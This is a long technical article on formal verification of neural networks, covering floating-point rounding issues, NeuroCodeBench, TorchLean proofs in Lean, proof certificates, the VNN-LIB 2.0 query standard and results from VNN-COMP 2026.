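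Engineers who verify a quantised network also have to train and deploy it, because verifying a quantised copy and deploying the original only replaces one mismatch with another. In 2020 Jia and Rinard considered the training and verification of quantised networks relatively neglected. Whole-number formats also need a rule for results that are too large to represent, and ONNX does not always supply one. Szász and colleagues see promise in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, because it allows a firm limit on the rounding error.

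### The network as a C program

Verifiers for ordinary software already follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, so one can write the network as a program and give it to them. In C, the network with the two constants and its property look like this:

```
float network(float x) {
  float s = x + 16777216.0f;
  return s - 16777216.0f;
}

int main() {
  float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.9f && x <= 1.0f);
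  float y = network(x);
  if (y < 0.5f) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The first line of `main` lets x be any 32-bit number, and the second limits it to the input box. The software verifier looks for a run that reaches `reach_error`. Every run here reaches it, so the correct verdict is "unsafe". The code specifies the order of the two operations, provided the compiler respects it. It also sets the input limits. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.9 is about 0.89999998, so the program allows an input that the real-number query excludes.

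NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark by Manino and colleagues, contains 912 such programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For the networks taken from VNN-COMP, a tool called onnx2c translates the ONNX model into C, and the VNN-LIB query becomes conditions in `main`. The benchmark includes the expected verdict for each program. For functions of a single number, Manino and colleagues established the verdict by trying every possible 32-bit input.

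Eight software verifiers were run on the benchmark, with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. About one in five definite verdicts was therefore wrong, a rate that would incur heavy penalties in VNN-COMP. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, whereas verifiers that use real numbers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons.

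Part of the difficulty is that C leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to the software library. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but the verifiers improved very little. Competition seems to have helped more. Most tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of NeuroCodeBench entered SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers. Version 2.0 joined SV-COMP in the 2026 edition and has had a more moderate effect so far.

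The benchmark also gives some evidence of how often the choice of implementation changes an answer. Of the problems taken from VNN-COMP, 208 had known counterexamples. Manino and colleagues ran these through the C programs, and for 206 of the problems at least one counterexample still violated the property. This suggests that a sat answer for an ordinary network usually still holds when the implementation changes. The researchers had no similar test for the properties that VNN-COMP verifiers had proved, so they took those verdicts on trust.

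### TorchLean and the translation step

onnx2c could make a mistake when translating a network into C, as could the importer in any verifier. Such a mistake can invalidate a proof even if all the arithmetic is exact. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, list typical mistakes, including wrong padding, a wrong batch axis and an incorrect mask in a language model. For example, a program that scores three images for three classes might add a bias for each image instead of each class. The shapes still fit, so the program runs and a verifier can prove properties of the wrong function.

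TorchLean is a system for writing, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. Each operator has one definition, used both to run the network and to reason about it. The size of each tensor is part of its type, and broadcasting, the expansion of a small tensor to match a larger one, must be written as an explicit operation. The same network graph can be interpreted using real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals.

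Networks that arrive as ONNX files must still be translated, so a Python program reads the model and the VNN-LIB query and writes a compact JSON bundle. A Lean program then loads the bundle, calculates bounds for each node and checks whether the final bounds rule out every counterexample. For the two-neuron network, plain intervals give output bounds of 0 and 2. These bounds show that the query "y > 2" is unsat, but leave "y > 1" undecided.

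George and colleagues tried this on 30 problems with MNIST networks, which classify handwritten digits:

| Where the bounds come from | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN with tuned bounds | 6 of 30 | 14.21 seconds |
| External program on a processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 seconds |
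| External program on a graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 seconds |

CROWN keeps each bound as a linear expression in the inputs, which is why it succeeded on some problems where separate ranges failed. The external programs proved more than twice as many properties, but their results do not count as checked until Lean has replayed the bounds, so at least seven of the 13 depend on the external program alone. In a simpler test on a digit classifier with one linear layer, Lean confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 images, in an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

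Someone who relies on the six checked MNIST results still has to trust several things outside the proof:

- The Python exporter has to interpret both files correctly. Lean sees only the JSON bundle, so if the exporter transposes a matrix, Lean checks the wrong network.
- The checker calculates its bounds with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. These are fast, but the kernel cannot reason about them.
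- The software and hardware that run the deployed network have to agree with TorchLean's definitions.

George and colleagues describe these results as verified by Lean. Because of the built-in numbers, this seems to mean that a program written in Lean accepted the bounds, which is weaker than a theorem checked entirely by the kernel.

TorchLean also contains its own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, which Lean can reason about but which is extremely slow to run. In one step of an experiment with a neural controller, a search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The rest of the software may account for part of that difference.

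The exporter might be easier to remove from the list. George and colleagues cite a formally verified converter that imports networks into the proof assistant Coq, built by Gummersbach and colleagues. Verifying a converter for ONNX would also require a precise definition of each operator.

### Certificates for unsat answers

TorchLean's checker can repeat a bound calculation because each node takes only one step. A branch-and-bound proof may take hours of searching, and rerunning the search would be slow and could reproduce any bug in the original. A proof certificate records just enough for a small program to confirm the result without repeating the search.

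For the two-neuron network and the query "y > 1", a certificate can list the four cases and say how often to use each input bound:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Uses of x0 ≤ 1 | Uses of −x1 ≤ 0 | Uses of x1 ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x0 − x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| inactive | active | x0 + x1 − 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| active | active | 2·x0 − 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

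In the last row, adding x0 ≤ 1 to itself gives 2·x0 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 1, which contradicts the query. The other rows work the same way. The checker must confirm that the four cases cover every input, that each expression for y is right and that the additions are correct. It does not search, and if it calculates with fractions, it makes no rounding errors.

The certificate grows with the number of cases. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits on the ACAS Xu property about a distant intruder, and a certificate of this kind would need an entry for every case that remained.

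Tool support is still limited. Marabou's proofs are one kind of certificate, and TorchLean accepts another, based on α,β-CROWN. These contain ranges for the neurons, linear bounds for each node, the settings that tightened those bounds and, where needed, a record of which ReLUs are active. A version of α,β-CROWN's full search inside Lean is still in development.

Roy and colleagues add that the lack of a formal meaning for VNN-LIB 1.0 hindered the development of certificates, since the statement a checker confirms must be precisely defined. The definition must include the kind of arithmetic, which VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify. For the network with the two constants, a certificate that y is never below 0.5 would pass any correct checker that used real numbers, even though the running network would return 0.

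## VNN-LIB 2.0, December 2025 to May 2026

VNN-LIB 2.0 began as a project by two of Matthew Daggitt's master's students, who worked with the Italian group behind version 1.0. In *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) asked other researchers in July to comment on a rough first draft and said he hoped that VNN-COMP would adopt the standard the following year. The draft had a formal grammar, but its definition of what a query means was unfinished. Daggitt announced the final version on 14 December 2025.

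Version 2.0 defines the language's syntax, types and meaning exactly, which version 1.0 did not. A query can also refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs of each, and to values inside the networks.

### Declaring a network

A query file starts with a line for the version of the standard. The network declarations come next and the assertions last. Without the version line, the query "is there an input with y > 1?" for the two-neuron network is:

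```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))

(assert (> Y[0,0] 1.0))
```

`declare-network` gives the network a name for use in the query. Each `declare-input` or `declare-output` line gives a variable's name, element type and shape. Here the input is a 1 × 2 tensor of 32-bit floating-point numbers, as in the ONNX file. In version 1.0, X meant input and Y meant output by convention. The declarations now make that distinction, so the user could call the variables `speed` and `advice`.

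X[0,1] is the entry in row 0 and column 1, counting both from zero. The user must give one index for each dimension, so X[0] is an error, not shorthand for the whole row.

For images, this removes the need to number the pixel values in a single sequence, so nobody has to know which index changes fastest. If a model stores a traffic sign as a 1 × 30 × 30 × 3 tensor, the entry for row 5, column 16 and blue is X[0,5,16,2], which version 1.0 wrote as X_500. If the model puts the colours first, its shape is 1 × 3 × 30 × 30, and X[0,5,16,2] is an error because there is no colour number 5. Swapping rows and columns in a square image would still not cause an error.

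The files don't become much shorter. Two lines replace the 2,743 that declared the traffic-sign network's variables, but the 5,400 bounds remain. The grammar has no way to bound a whole tensor at once, or to define ε once and use it in every bound.

### An interface and not a file

The declaration above doesn't name an ONNX file, so the user supplies one when calling the verifier and states which declared network it belongs to. Any model with one 1 × 2 input and one 1 × 1 output of the right type can be used, regardless of its internal structure.

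The declared names don't have to match those in the ONNX file either. The small network's file calls its tensors x and y, and a new export might call them `input.1` and `17`. Renaming them doesn't affect the query, because the verifier matches inputs and outputs by order, so the first declared input is the model's first input, and so on.

The designers give two reasons for this. A query should constrain the function a network computes, not how a particular format stores it. It should also still work after the network is exported again, since competition benchmarks would otherwise break whenever a tool changed its naming.

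Matching by order also has a weakness, because it can miss a swap between inputs of the same shape. If a new export swaps an image with ten numbers of metadata, the shapes no longer fit and the verifier can reject the file. But if it swaps the pictures from a left and a right camera, the shapes still fit, so every bound for the left picture applies to the right one and the types don't reveal the mistake. Matching by name would have caught it, but would also have caused many false alarms.

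The types do catch some wrong pairings of query and model. They still cannot tell the 45 ACAS Xu networks apart.

### A name for a value inside the network

`declare-hidden` lets a query refer to an intermediate tensor. The ONNX file for the small network calls the tensor after the ReLU h, so the user can ask whether both neurons are ever active at once:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
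  (declare-hidden H float32 [1,2] "h")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
```

After the same four bounds on X, the query needs only two more lines:

```
(assert (> H[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (> H[0,1] 0.0))
```

The answer is sat, for example at (1, 0.5), where both neurons give 0.5. The old SMT-LIB formula could express this query, but VNN-LIB 1.0 could not. The designers have larger networks in mind, such as encoder-decoder networks, where a user can now constrain the internal code that one part produces from the input and another part reads.

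The string "h" is the only part of the query that depends on the contents of the model file. Inputs and outputs can be matched by their order, but a network may have thousands of internal tensors, so the query has to identify an internal tensor by name. The name refers to the tensor rather than the node that produces it, because an ONNX node can have several outputs.

This also makes such queries more fragile. If a new export renames the tensor `h` to `relu_1`, the verifier should report an error because the file no longer has a tensor `h`. It would be worse if the new export used the name `h` for the tensor before the ReLU. That tensor has the same type and shape, so the query would pass every check. The verifier would then return sat instead of unsat for the query "Is `H[0,0]` ever negative?"

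### Monotonicity as two declarations

The property that raising x0 never lowers the output compares two runs of one network. Version 1.0 required a merged ONNX model with both runs inside it. Version 2.0 needs only the original file and two declarations:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
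  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,0] 0.0) (<= C[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,1] 0.0) (<= C[0,1] 1.0)))

(assert (>= C[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== C[0,1] A[0,1]))
(assert (< D[0,0] B[0,0]))
```

A and B belong to the first run, and C and D belong to the second. The first four assertions keep both inputs inside the square. The next two require the second run's x0 to be at least as large as the first run's, and its x1 to be the same. The last assertion requires the second run's output to be lower than the first's, which would violate the property.

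The answer is unsat, as it was with the merged model. It is also unsat in 32-bit arithmetic, as long as both runs add the numbers in the same order. This network only adds, subtracts and applies ReLUs, and rounding can make two different numbers equal but never makes the smaller one larger than the other.

For x1, the user exchanges the roles of the two coordinates:

```
(assert (== C[0,0] A[0,0]))
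(assert (>= C[0,1] A[0,1]))
```

This query is sat. The first run outputs 0.5 for A = (0.5, 0), and the second outputs 0 for C = (0.5, 0.5). Raising x1 lowered the output, so the network is not monotonic in x1.

The merged model needed an extra output to keep x0 + d within the square, but here the bounds on C do that. The comparison in the last line must still be strict. A verifier that works only on boxes still cannot use the condition C[0,0] ≥ A[0,0], so the new syntax does not by itself make the query solvable.

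### The same file, or the same graph with other weights

`equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same model file. If the user supplies two different files, the verifier should reject them, even if they compute the same function. The two declarations must agree on the types and shapes of all inputs and outputs. They can list different hidden tensors, but a hidden tensor named in both must have the same type and shape in each.

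Omitting the `equal-to` line and supplying the same file twice would not change the query's answer. The line lets the verifier copy bounds from one run to the other and match up their neurons, which it could not do with the merged model.

`isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The shapes must match, but the element types may differ, and the hidden tensors may have different names. Bounds depend on the weights, so a verifier can't copy them from one network to the other, but it can still work with differences between matching neurons.

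Suppose retraining changes the small network's first neuron from ReLU(x0 − x1) to ReLU(1.1·x0 − x1), and the user wants to know whether the outputs ever differ by more than 0.2 on the same input. After equating C with A, the query ends with:

```
(assert (or (> (- D[0,0] B[0,0]) 0.2)
            (> (- B[0,0] D[0,0]) 0.2)))
```

Bounding each network's output separately is too loose to settle this query. Intervals put the old output between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.1, which only shows that the difference lies between −2 and 2.1. But the ReLU inputs of the two networks' first neurons differ by 0.1·x0, which is at most 0.1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The second neurons are identical, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1 (plus a tiny rounding error), and a verifier can prove the query unsat without splitting.

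The designers expect this kind of sharing to improve efficiency drastically, but they report no measurements. The improvement is plausible for small changes in the weights, where the differences stay small through many layers. A verifier can also ignore the line and treat the two networks as unrelated.

Neither kind of line may refer to a declaration that has a line of either kind. With three runs of one network, the second and third must both refer to the first. This rules out circular references, and the designers argue that it loses no expressive power, because equality and isomorphism are transitive. The argument holds for each relation on its own, but not always when a query uses both. For example, a user who wants to know whether retraining has made a network less monotonic needs two runs of the old network and two of the new one. The second old run can be declared equal to the first,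 and the first new run isomorphic to it. But the second new run cannot then be declared equal to the first new run, because that run already has an `isomorphic-to` line. The query still means the same thing, but the verifier gets less information than the user could have given it.

### What a model format has to supply

A query that contains Y[0,0] has a meaning only if someone defines how the model computes Y. An SMT-LIB formula avoids this problem by containing the whole network. VNN-LIB leaves the network in ONNX, which keeps gaining operator sets, so a definition tied to one version of ONNX would soon be out of date.

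The designers therefore listed what VNN-LIB needs from a model format and called such a package a network theory. It consists of:

- element types, such as float32 and int16, with the constants that belong to each type and the meaning of addition, multiplication and comparison for them
- tensors, with a rule for which type and shape each one has
- models, with the types and shapes of their inputs and outputs, and a test for whether two models are isomorphic
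- names for the tensors inside a model
- the function that each model computes, including the values of those internal tensors

The rest of the standard takes the network theory as a parameter. It defines queries in terms of "the element types" and "the function the model computes" and leaves the theory to specify both. When ONNX publishes a new operator set, the theory needs updating, but the definition of VNN-LIB doesn't. Another model format, such as NNEF, could in principle have its own theory.

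ONNX still has no formal definition of its operators, so even an exactly defined query about a convolutional network refers to a function that nobody has defined exactly. A network theory doesn't fix this, but it does show what is missing. The SONNX group's Why3 definitions could become part of an ONNX theory, which would give queries about networks with those operators a complete formal meaning.

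A network theory also treats every model as a function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Graphics cards that add numbers in a different order on each run can give different outputs for the same input, so no network theory describes their results exactly.

### The meaning of a query

With the network theory in place, the meaning of a query fits on one line. Let N be its network declarations, A its assertions, and M the model files that the user supplies. The query is satisfiable if

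∃X such that every a in A is true in Δ(N, M, X)

X assigns a tensor to every declared input. Δ(N, M, X) lists these input tensors and the values that the models compute from them for every declared output and hidden tensor.

In the monotonicity query for x1, M assigns the small network's file to both f and g. If X is A = (0.5, 0) and C = (0.5, 0.5), running the model twice gives B = 0.5 and D = 0. The assertions are then statements about numbers, such as 0.5 ≥ 0 or 0 < 0.5. All of them are true, so the query is sat. An unsat answer requires every possible X to make at least one assertion false.

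This formula settles the disagreement over what output constraints describe. They describe a counterexample, as VNN-COMP assumed, rather than the safe zone, as Demarchi and colleagues treated them for their car controller.

The definition also determines what a verifier has to return. A satisfying assignment contains the inputs to every declared network and no outputs, because the outputs can be computed from the inputs and the models. A tool that follows the definition therefore cannot produce the mismatched outputs seen at VNN-COMP 2025.

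### Which assertions have a type

Every variable has the type and shape given in its declaration, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. For example, a network that looks for an object in a picture could have two outputs. `bbox` (int16, shape 1 × 4) gives the box around the object, and `logits` (float32, shape 1 × 1000) gives a score for each class.

| Assertion | Verdict | Reason |
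|---|---|---|
| `(>= logits[0,3] 0.5)` | accepted | both sides are float32 |
| `(>= bbox[0,3] 0.5)` | rejected | 0.5 is not a 16-bit integer |
| `(>= logits[0,0] bbox[0,0])` | rejected | float32 against int16 |
| `(<= logits[0,1000] 1.0)` | rejected | the last valid index is 999 |
| `(<= 0.0 1.0)` | rejected | no variable, so no type |

A constant has no type of its own, and the checker takes the type from the variables around it. This explains the last row, which looks odd because 0 is at most 1.

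The ban on mixing types is stricter than it has to be. A verifier could convert any 16-bit floating-point number to 32 bits without loss, but the standard doesn't currently allow this. A ban is easier to implement consistently across verifiers than a table of permitted conversions.

However, the ban conflicts with one purpose of `isomorphic-to`. The designers give quantised networks as an example, which is why isomorphic networks may have different element types. If the original takes float32 inputs and the quantised copy takes int8, no assertion can require the two inputs to be equal, because the comparison has no type. A query comparing the two works only if the copy keeps float32 at its inputs and outputs, or if the user gives up exact number types.

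Types also determine the arithmetic inside the query. In a float32 query, `+` is 32-bit addition with rounding. The written definition of a sum with more than two terms is only that it follows from addition "in the obvious way", but the order of floating-point operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.95 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting 16,777,216 from 0.95 and then adding 16,777,216 gives 1.

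Floating-point numbers affect the negation of a property too. The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not". Over the real numbers this costs nothing, because every comparison has an opposite, and the user can negate y ≤ 1 by writing y > 1. In floating-point arithmetic a network that overflows can return NaN ("not a number"), and by the usual rules every ordering comparison with NaN is false. An output of NaN violates y ≤ 1, but it doesn't satisfy y > 1 either, so the query would miss it. A careful user would write:

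```
(assert (or (> Y[0,0] 1.0) (!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])))
```

The second part detects NaN, because NaN is the only value that does not equal itself. The small network cannot produce NaN on inputs between 0 and 1, but a deep network with large weights might.

### Permission to ignore rounding

Many verifiers calculate with real numbers, so they could not comply with the standard if every query had to use float32 or another ONNX type. The designers added a type called `real` to avoid this.

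A user who writes `real` in a declaration lets the verifier treat the model as a function on the real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network. If one declaration in a query uses `real`, all of them must. The declarations then have to match the shapes in the ONNX file, but not its number types.

Formally, `real` needs no new rules for queries, because the designers build a second network theory from the first, and all the definitions for declarations and assertions apply to it unchanged. The second theory has the same models, but its only element type is the real numbers, and each model's function is the one it computes in exact arithmetic rather than floating point.

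For the network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number, the answer to the query "is there an x between 0.9 and 1 with y < 0.5?" depends on the type. The correct answer is unsat with `real`, and sat with `float32` if the software performs both operations as written. Under version 1.0, a verifier could give either answer, and nothing in the file could show which was right.

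The `real` type may change little in practice. It is the only type that most existing verifiers can handle correctly, so people who want answers will use it whether or not rounding matters to them. Whoever writes the query also gives the permission to ignore rounding, and may not know what hardware the network will run on or how large the rounding errors will be. `real` sets no limit on those errors, so an engineer with a margin of 10⁻³ writes the same file as one with no margin.

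Another difficulty is that VNN-COMP checks counterexamples using different arithmetic from the standard. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-COMP 2026 ran each reported input through ONNX Runtime, and they acknowledge that its finite-precision result need not match the real arithmetic that many verifiers assume. Suppose a benchmark contained the network with the two constants and a `real` query. A verifier that answered unsat would be right by the definition of the language. But if a competitor submitted x = 0.95 and ONNX Runtime performed both operations as written, the check would accept it as a counterexample and count the correct answer as wrong. Ordinary networks rarely come this close to the point where rounding changes the answer.

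Even so, `real` seems better than the alternatives. Rejecting the existing verifiers would have left the standard with hardly any tools, and accepting them silently would have repeated the fault of version 1.0. The assumption is now explicit in the file, where readers can see it and certificate checkers can use it. Support for `float32` queries can also distinguish verifiers that handle floating-point numbers properly. How exact these queries are still depends on ONNX, which doesn't always specify the order of additions.

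### Asking a verifier what it supports

The SMT-LIB formula for the small network began with `(set-logic QF_LRA)`, which specifies that the formula has no quantifiers and uses only linear arithmetic over the real numbers. VNN-LIB 2.0 adopts the practice of naming parts of the language, and defines logics and theories for the parts that different verifiers may support.

This lets developers adopt the new standard in stages. A verifier may accept only queries about a single network, or reject queries that use hidden tensors or products of variables. Daggitt lists three steps for upgrading a solver: add one of the official parsers, change the code that traverses the property, and support the new command-line format. He expects this to be relatively painless, and planned for a team of students to offer help in early 2026. That sounds realistic for developers who only want their verifier to do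 what it did before. Reasoning about two networks at once is a much larger research problem, but developers don't have to support it.

The command-line interface standardises how other programs call a verifier. It also includes a command, `supports`, with which a verifier reports its capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. Its scripts install each registered verifier, run the command, save the answer and delete the verifier again. A user can then search the saved answers:

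```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

This should list the verifiers that accept convolutions and, judging by the name, polynomial arithmetic. The search ignores any criterion the user leaves out. DNNV used its own code for this kind of check on 13 verifiers, and someone had to update that code whenever a verifier changed. With `supports`, each developer maintains the information for one tool.

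The database records what developers claim their verifiers support, but its scripts do not test those claims. A developer whose importer ignores the transB setting would still list Gemm as a supported operator. Because VNN-LIB 2.0 allows partial support, two verifiers can both comply with it and have little in common beyond the simplest queries. Verifiers had the same problem with ONNX in 2021, but users can now check what each verifier claims to support before running anything.

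### Official parsers

Under version 1.0, every developer had to write their own parser, and the parsers were inconsistent. For version 2.0, the team produced a C++ library that reads a query and checks its types, with versions for Python and Julia. In the July draft, Daggitt describes a parser extracted automatically from the grammar, which makes it hard for the parser and the grammar to differ.

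The team claims a speed-up of 2 to 1,000 times. This wide range mostly reflects how slow some of the old parsers were, and a verifier that already had a fast parser would gain little.

*VNN-LIB Python*, the Python package, can also rewrite queries. It puts them into disjunctive normal form, simplifies linear expressions, and converts a query to the format with boxes and tables that earlier competitions used. A developer can therefore read the new files and leave the rest of a verifier alone, at least for queries about one network. (The version numbers invite confusion: package 1.0 reads VNN-LIB 2.0, and package 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0.)

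Queries now have a formal meaning, which makes it possible to check whether such rewriting preserves it. Converting a query to disjunctive normal form preserves its meaning for every number type, because the conversion only rearranges "and" and "or". Simplifying arithmetic preserves the meaning of `real` queries but can change that of `float32` queries because of rounding. For example, a tool that simplified (X + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 to X in a `float32` query would change the problem.

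### The standard in Agda

The designers also wrote the standard in Agda, the proof assistant that Daggitt and colleagues had used for the car on the windy road. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026), published in April by the University of Western Australia and the University of Genoa, is a fixed copy of this work. It defines the syntax, the type system and the meaning of queries in a form that Agda can check.

A definition in Agda of what queries mean must cover every construct that the syntax allows, so nobody can add `declare-hidden` to the grammar without defining its value. The definition must also specify the order of additions in a long sum, because an Agda function has to perform them in some order.

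These checks show that the definitions fit together, but not that they are the intended ones. For example, the published typing rule for `isomorphic-to` mistakenly gives a conclusion about `equal-to`. Read literally, it would let a float32 network count as equal to an int8 one. Agda might still accept the rule as printed, because a rule that is too permissive can be well formed.

The larger benefit may come later, because developers can now try to prove in Agda that a compiler produces the right query, that a rewriting step preserves the query's meaning, or that a certificate checker accepts only correct certificates. Vehicle already has an Agda proof for its translation into queries, and such a proof could now use the official definition of a query. The C++ library would still need separate scrutiny, because a proof about the Agda definitions doesn't cover its code.

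### What a query still cannot express

The formula for a query begins with "there exists" and can't contain "for all" after that. Version 2.0 therefore still can't express the property that for every x0 there is an x1 with y ≥ x0. It also can't express fairness criteria that involve probabilities over a population.

The only variables in a query are those of its networks. In the monotonicity query, the user therefore writes C[0,0] ≥ A[0,0] instead of naming the increase d. This is easy in a small example, but if a property has several intermediate quantities, someone has to eliminate them first, which Vehicle's compiler does.

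Arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Products of variables allow curved regions, which the linear arithmetic of version 1.0 did not. The user can limit the small network's input to a quarter of a disc, for example, by adding

```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0,0] X[0,0]) (* X[0,1] X[0,1])) 1.0))
```

to the bounds. Some missing operations are easy to avoid over the real numbers. A limit on a/b becomes a limit on a if b is positive and one multiplies both sides by it, and an absolute value turns into two comparisons. Sines and exponentials have no such substitute, so a property about an electric grid still needs extra nodes in the ONNX model.

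All the models in a query also have to come from a single network theory. If each ONNX operator set has its own theory, a query cannot combine a network exported for operator set 13 with one exported for operator set 22. This would affect comparing an old network with its retrained successor, since the export software may have changed in between. Someone would have to convert one of the files first and rely on the conversion being correct.

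The designers expect the language to keep growing and have already received proposals to add a standard format for proof certificates and access to a network's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. With derivatives, a verifier could check monotonicity by searching for a point where the output falls as x0 rises, and the query would need only one run of the network. For ReLU networks, the extension would first have to define the derivative at the corners, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1.

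## The first competition to use VNN-LIB 2.0, July to November 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 was the first competition with queries written in VNN-LIB 2.0. Teams submitted their tools by mid-July, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues count eleven teams but list thirteen tools. The numbers match if each of the groups at Stony Brook and Vanderbilt, which entered two tools apiece, counts as one team.

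A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and otherwise the extended track. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. (One table in the organisers' report puts seven of the 24 in the extended track, but their results treat all 24 as regular.)

### Two versions of every regular benchmark

All 24 regular benchmarks came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. If a tool didn't support a construct in the 2.0 file, it could read the 1.0 file instead. This made the move to 2.0 easier for developers, but a good score in the regular track doesn't show that a tool can read VNN-LIB 2.0.

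According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools handled most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 for the rest, but they don't say which tools fell back. SobolBox accepted only version 1.0. NeuralSAT may have depended on it too. Its entry lists the same version of its code as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and that code is older than the final standard, though the listing may be out of date. PyRAT's developers, however, extended their tool to handle several inputs and several networks.

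The organisers want to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 and its standard command-line interface next year. Tools like SobolBox will then need a new parser.

### The four benchmarks with no 1.0 version

Four of the extended benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. They had 50 instances each, so they made up 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained descriptions of these benchmarks from their proposers. The properties and features in this table are therefore inferred from the names:

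| Benchmark | Probable property | Feature of VNN-LIB 2.0 it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | two networks with the same graph but different weights give similar scores | two networks linked by `isomorphic-to` |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | raising an input never moves a score in the wrong direction | two runs of one network, linked by `equal-to` |
| Adaptive cruise control (non-linear) | the car keeps a safe distance | products of variables |
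| Smart-turn multimodal | the output stays acceptable when inputs of different kinds vary | several input tensors |

Cruise control could require multiplying variables, because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Roy and colleagues also added hidden tensors to the language, but none of the four names suggests a query about them.

Six tools solved at least one of these instances. In each cell, the number of properties proved comes before the number of violations found:

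| Tool | Isomorphic | Monotonic | Cruise control | Smart-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 34 + 16 | 0 + 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 | 0 + 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 | none |
| CORA | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | none | none |
| NNV | none | 0 + 50 | 18 + 1 | none |
| n2v | none | none | 23 + 16 | none |

CORA is a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, and n2v is a Python successor to NNV.

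All 100 monotonicity and smart-turn instances had a violation, so they tested whether a tool could read the query and find a counterexample, but not whether it could prove that a property holds. A counterexample to monotonicity only requires two inputs whose scores are in the wrong order, and nobody designed the ACAS Xu scores to be monotonic.

The isomorphic benchmark is therefore the only one of the four that seems to have tested proofs about more than one network. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of its instances, each with a time limit of about 100 seconds.

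PyRAT's developers credit their results on the new queries to relational zonotopes. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of a few shared terms. For the two-neuron network, x0 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, where e1 and e2 lie between −1 and 1. In the earlier retraining example, the first neuron's input changes from x0 − x1 to 1.1·x0 − x1, so the two versions compute

old: 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2
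new: 0.05 + 0.55·e1 − 0.5·e2

When we subtract the old value from the new one, e2 cancels and leaves 0.05 + 0.05·e1, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

The competition didn't measure how much this helps, because nobody ran the same queries on merged models for comparison.

### Exact inputs and nearly exact outputs

Verifiers and the software that checks their counterexamples round their results, so a genuine counterexample can appear to violate a constraint slightly. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance.

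This tolerance could change the answer to a query, such as "is there an input with y > 1?" for the two-neuron network. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the input (1.0001, 0) would be allowed even though it is slightly outside the box. It gives h1 = 1.0001, h2 = 0.0001 and y = 1.0002, so it would count as a counterexample even though the property y ≤ 1 is true for every input in the box. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct.

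In 2026 the input had to satisfy the query exactly. The organisers ran it through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and checked the output against the query. If the output met the constraints exactly, the counterexample was "correct". If it met them only within 10⁻⁴, the counterexample was "correct with tolerance". Here is how the rule would apply to the small network:

| Query | Reported input | Output y | Result |
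|---|---|---|---|
| y > 1 | (1.0001, 0) | 1.0002 | incorrect, because the input is outside the box |
| y > 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | incorrect, because the output is too low |
| y > 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | correct with tolerance |
| y ≥ 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | correct |

A counterexample that was correct with tolerance still earned full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise a tool that had answered unsat.

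The property in the third row is true. A tool that proves it earns points, and the new rule protects that tool from a penalty, but the tool that reports (1, 0) also earns points for the contradictory answer.

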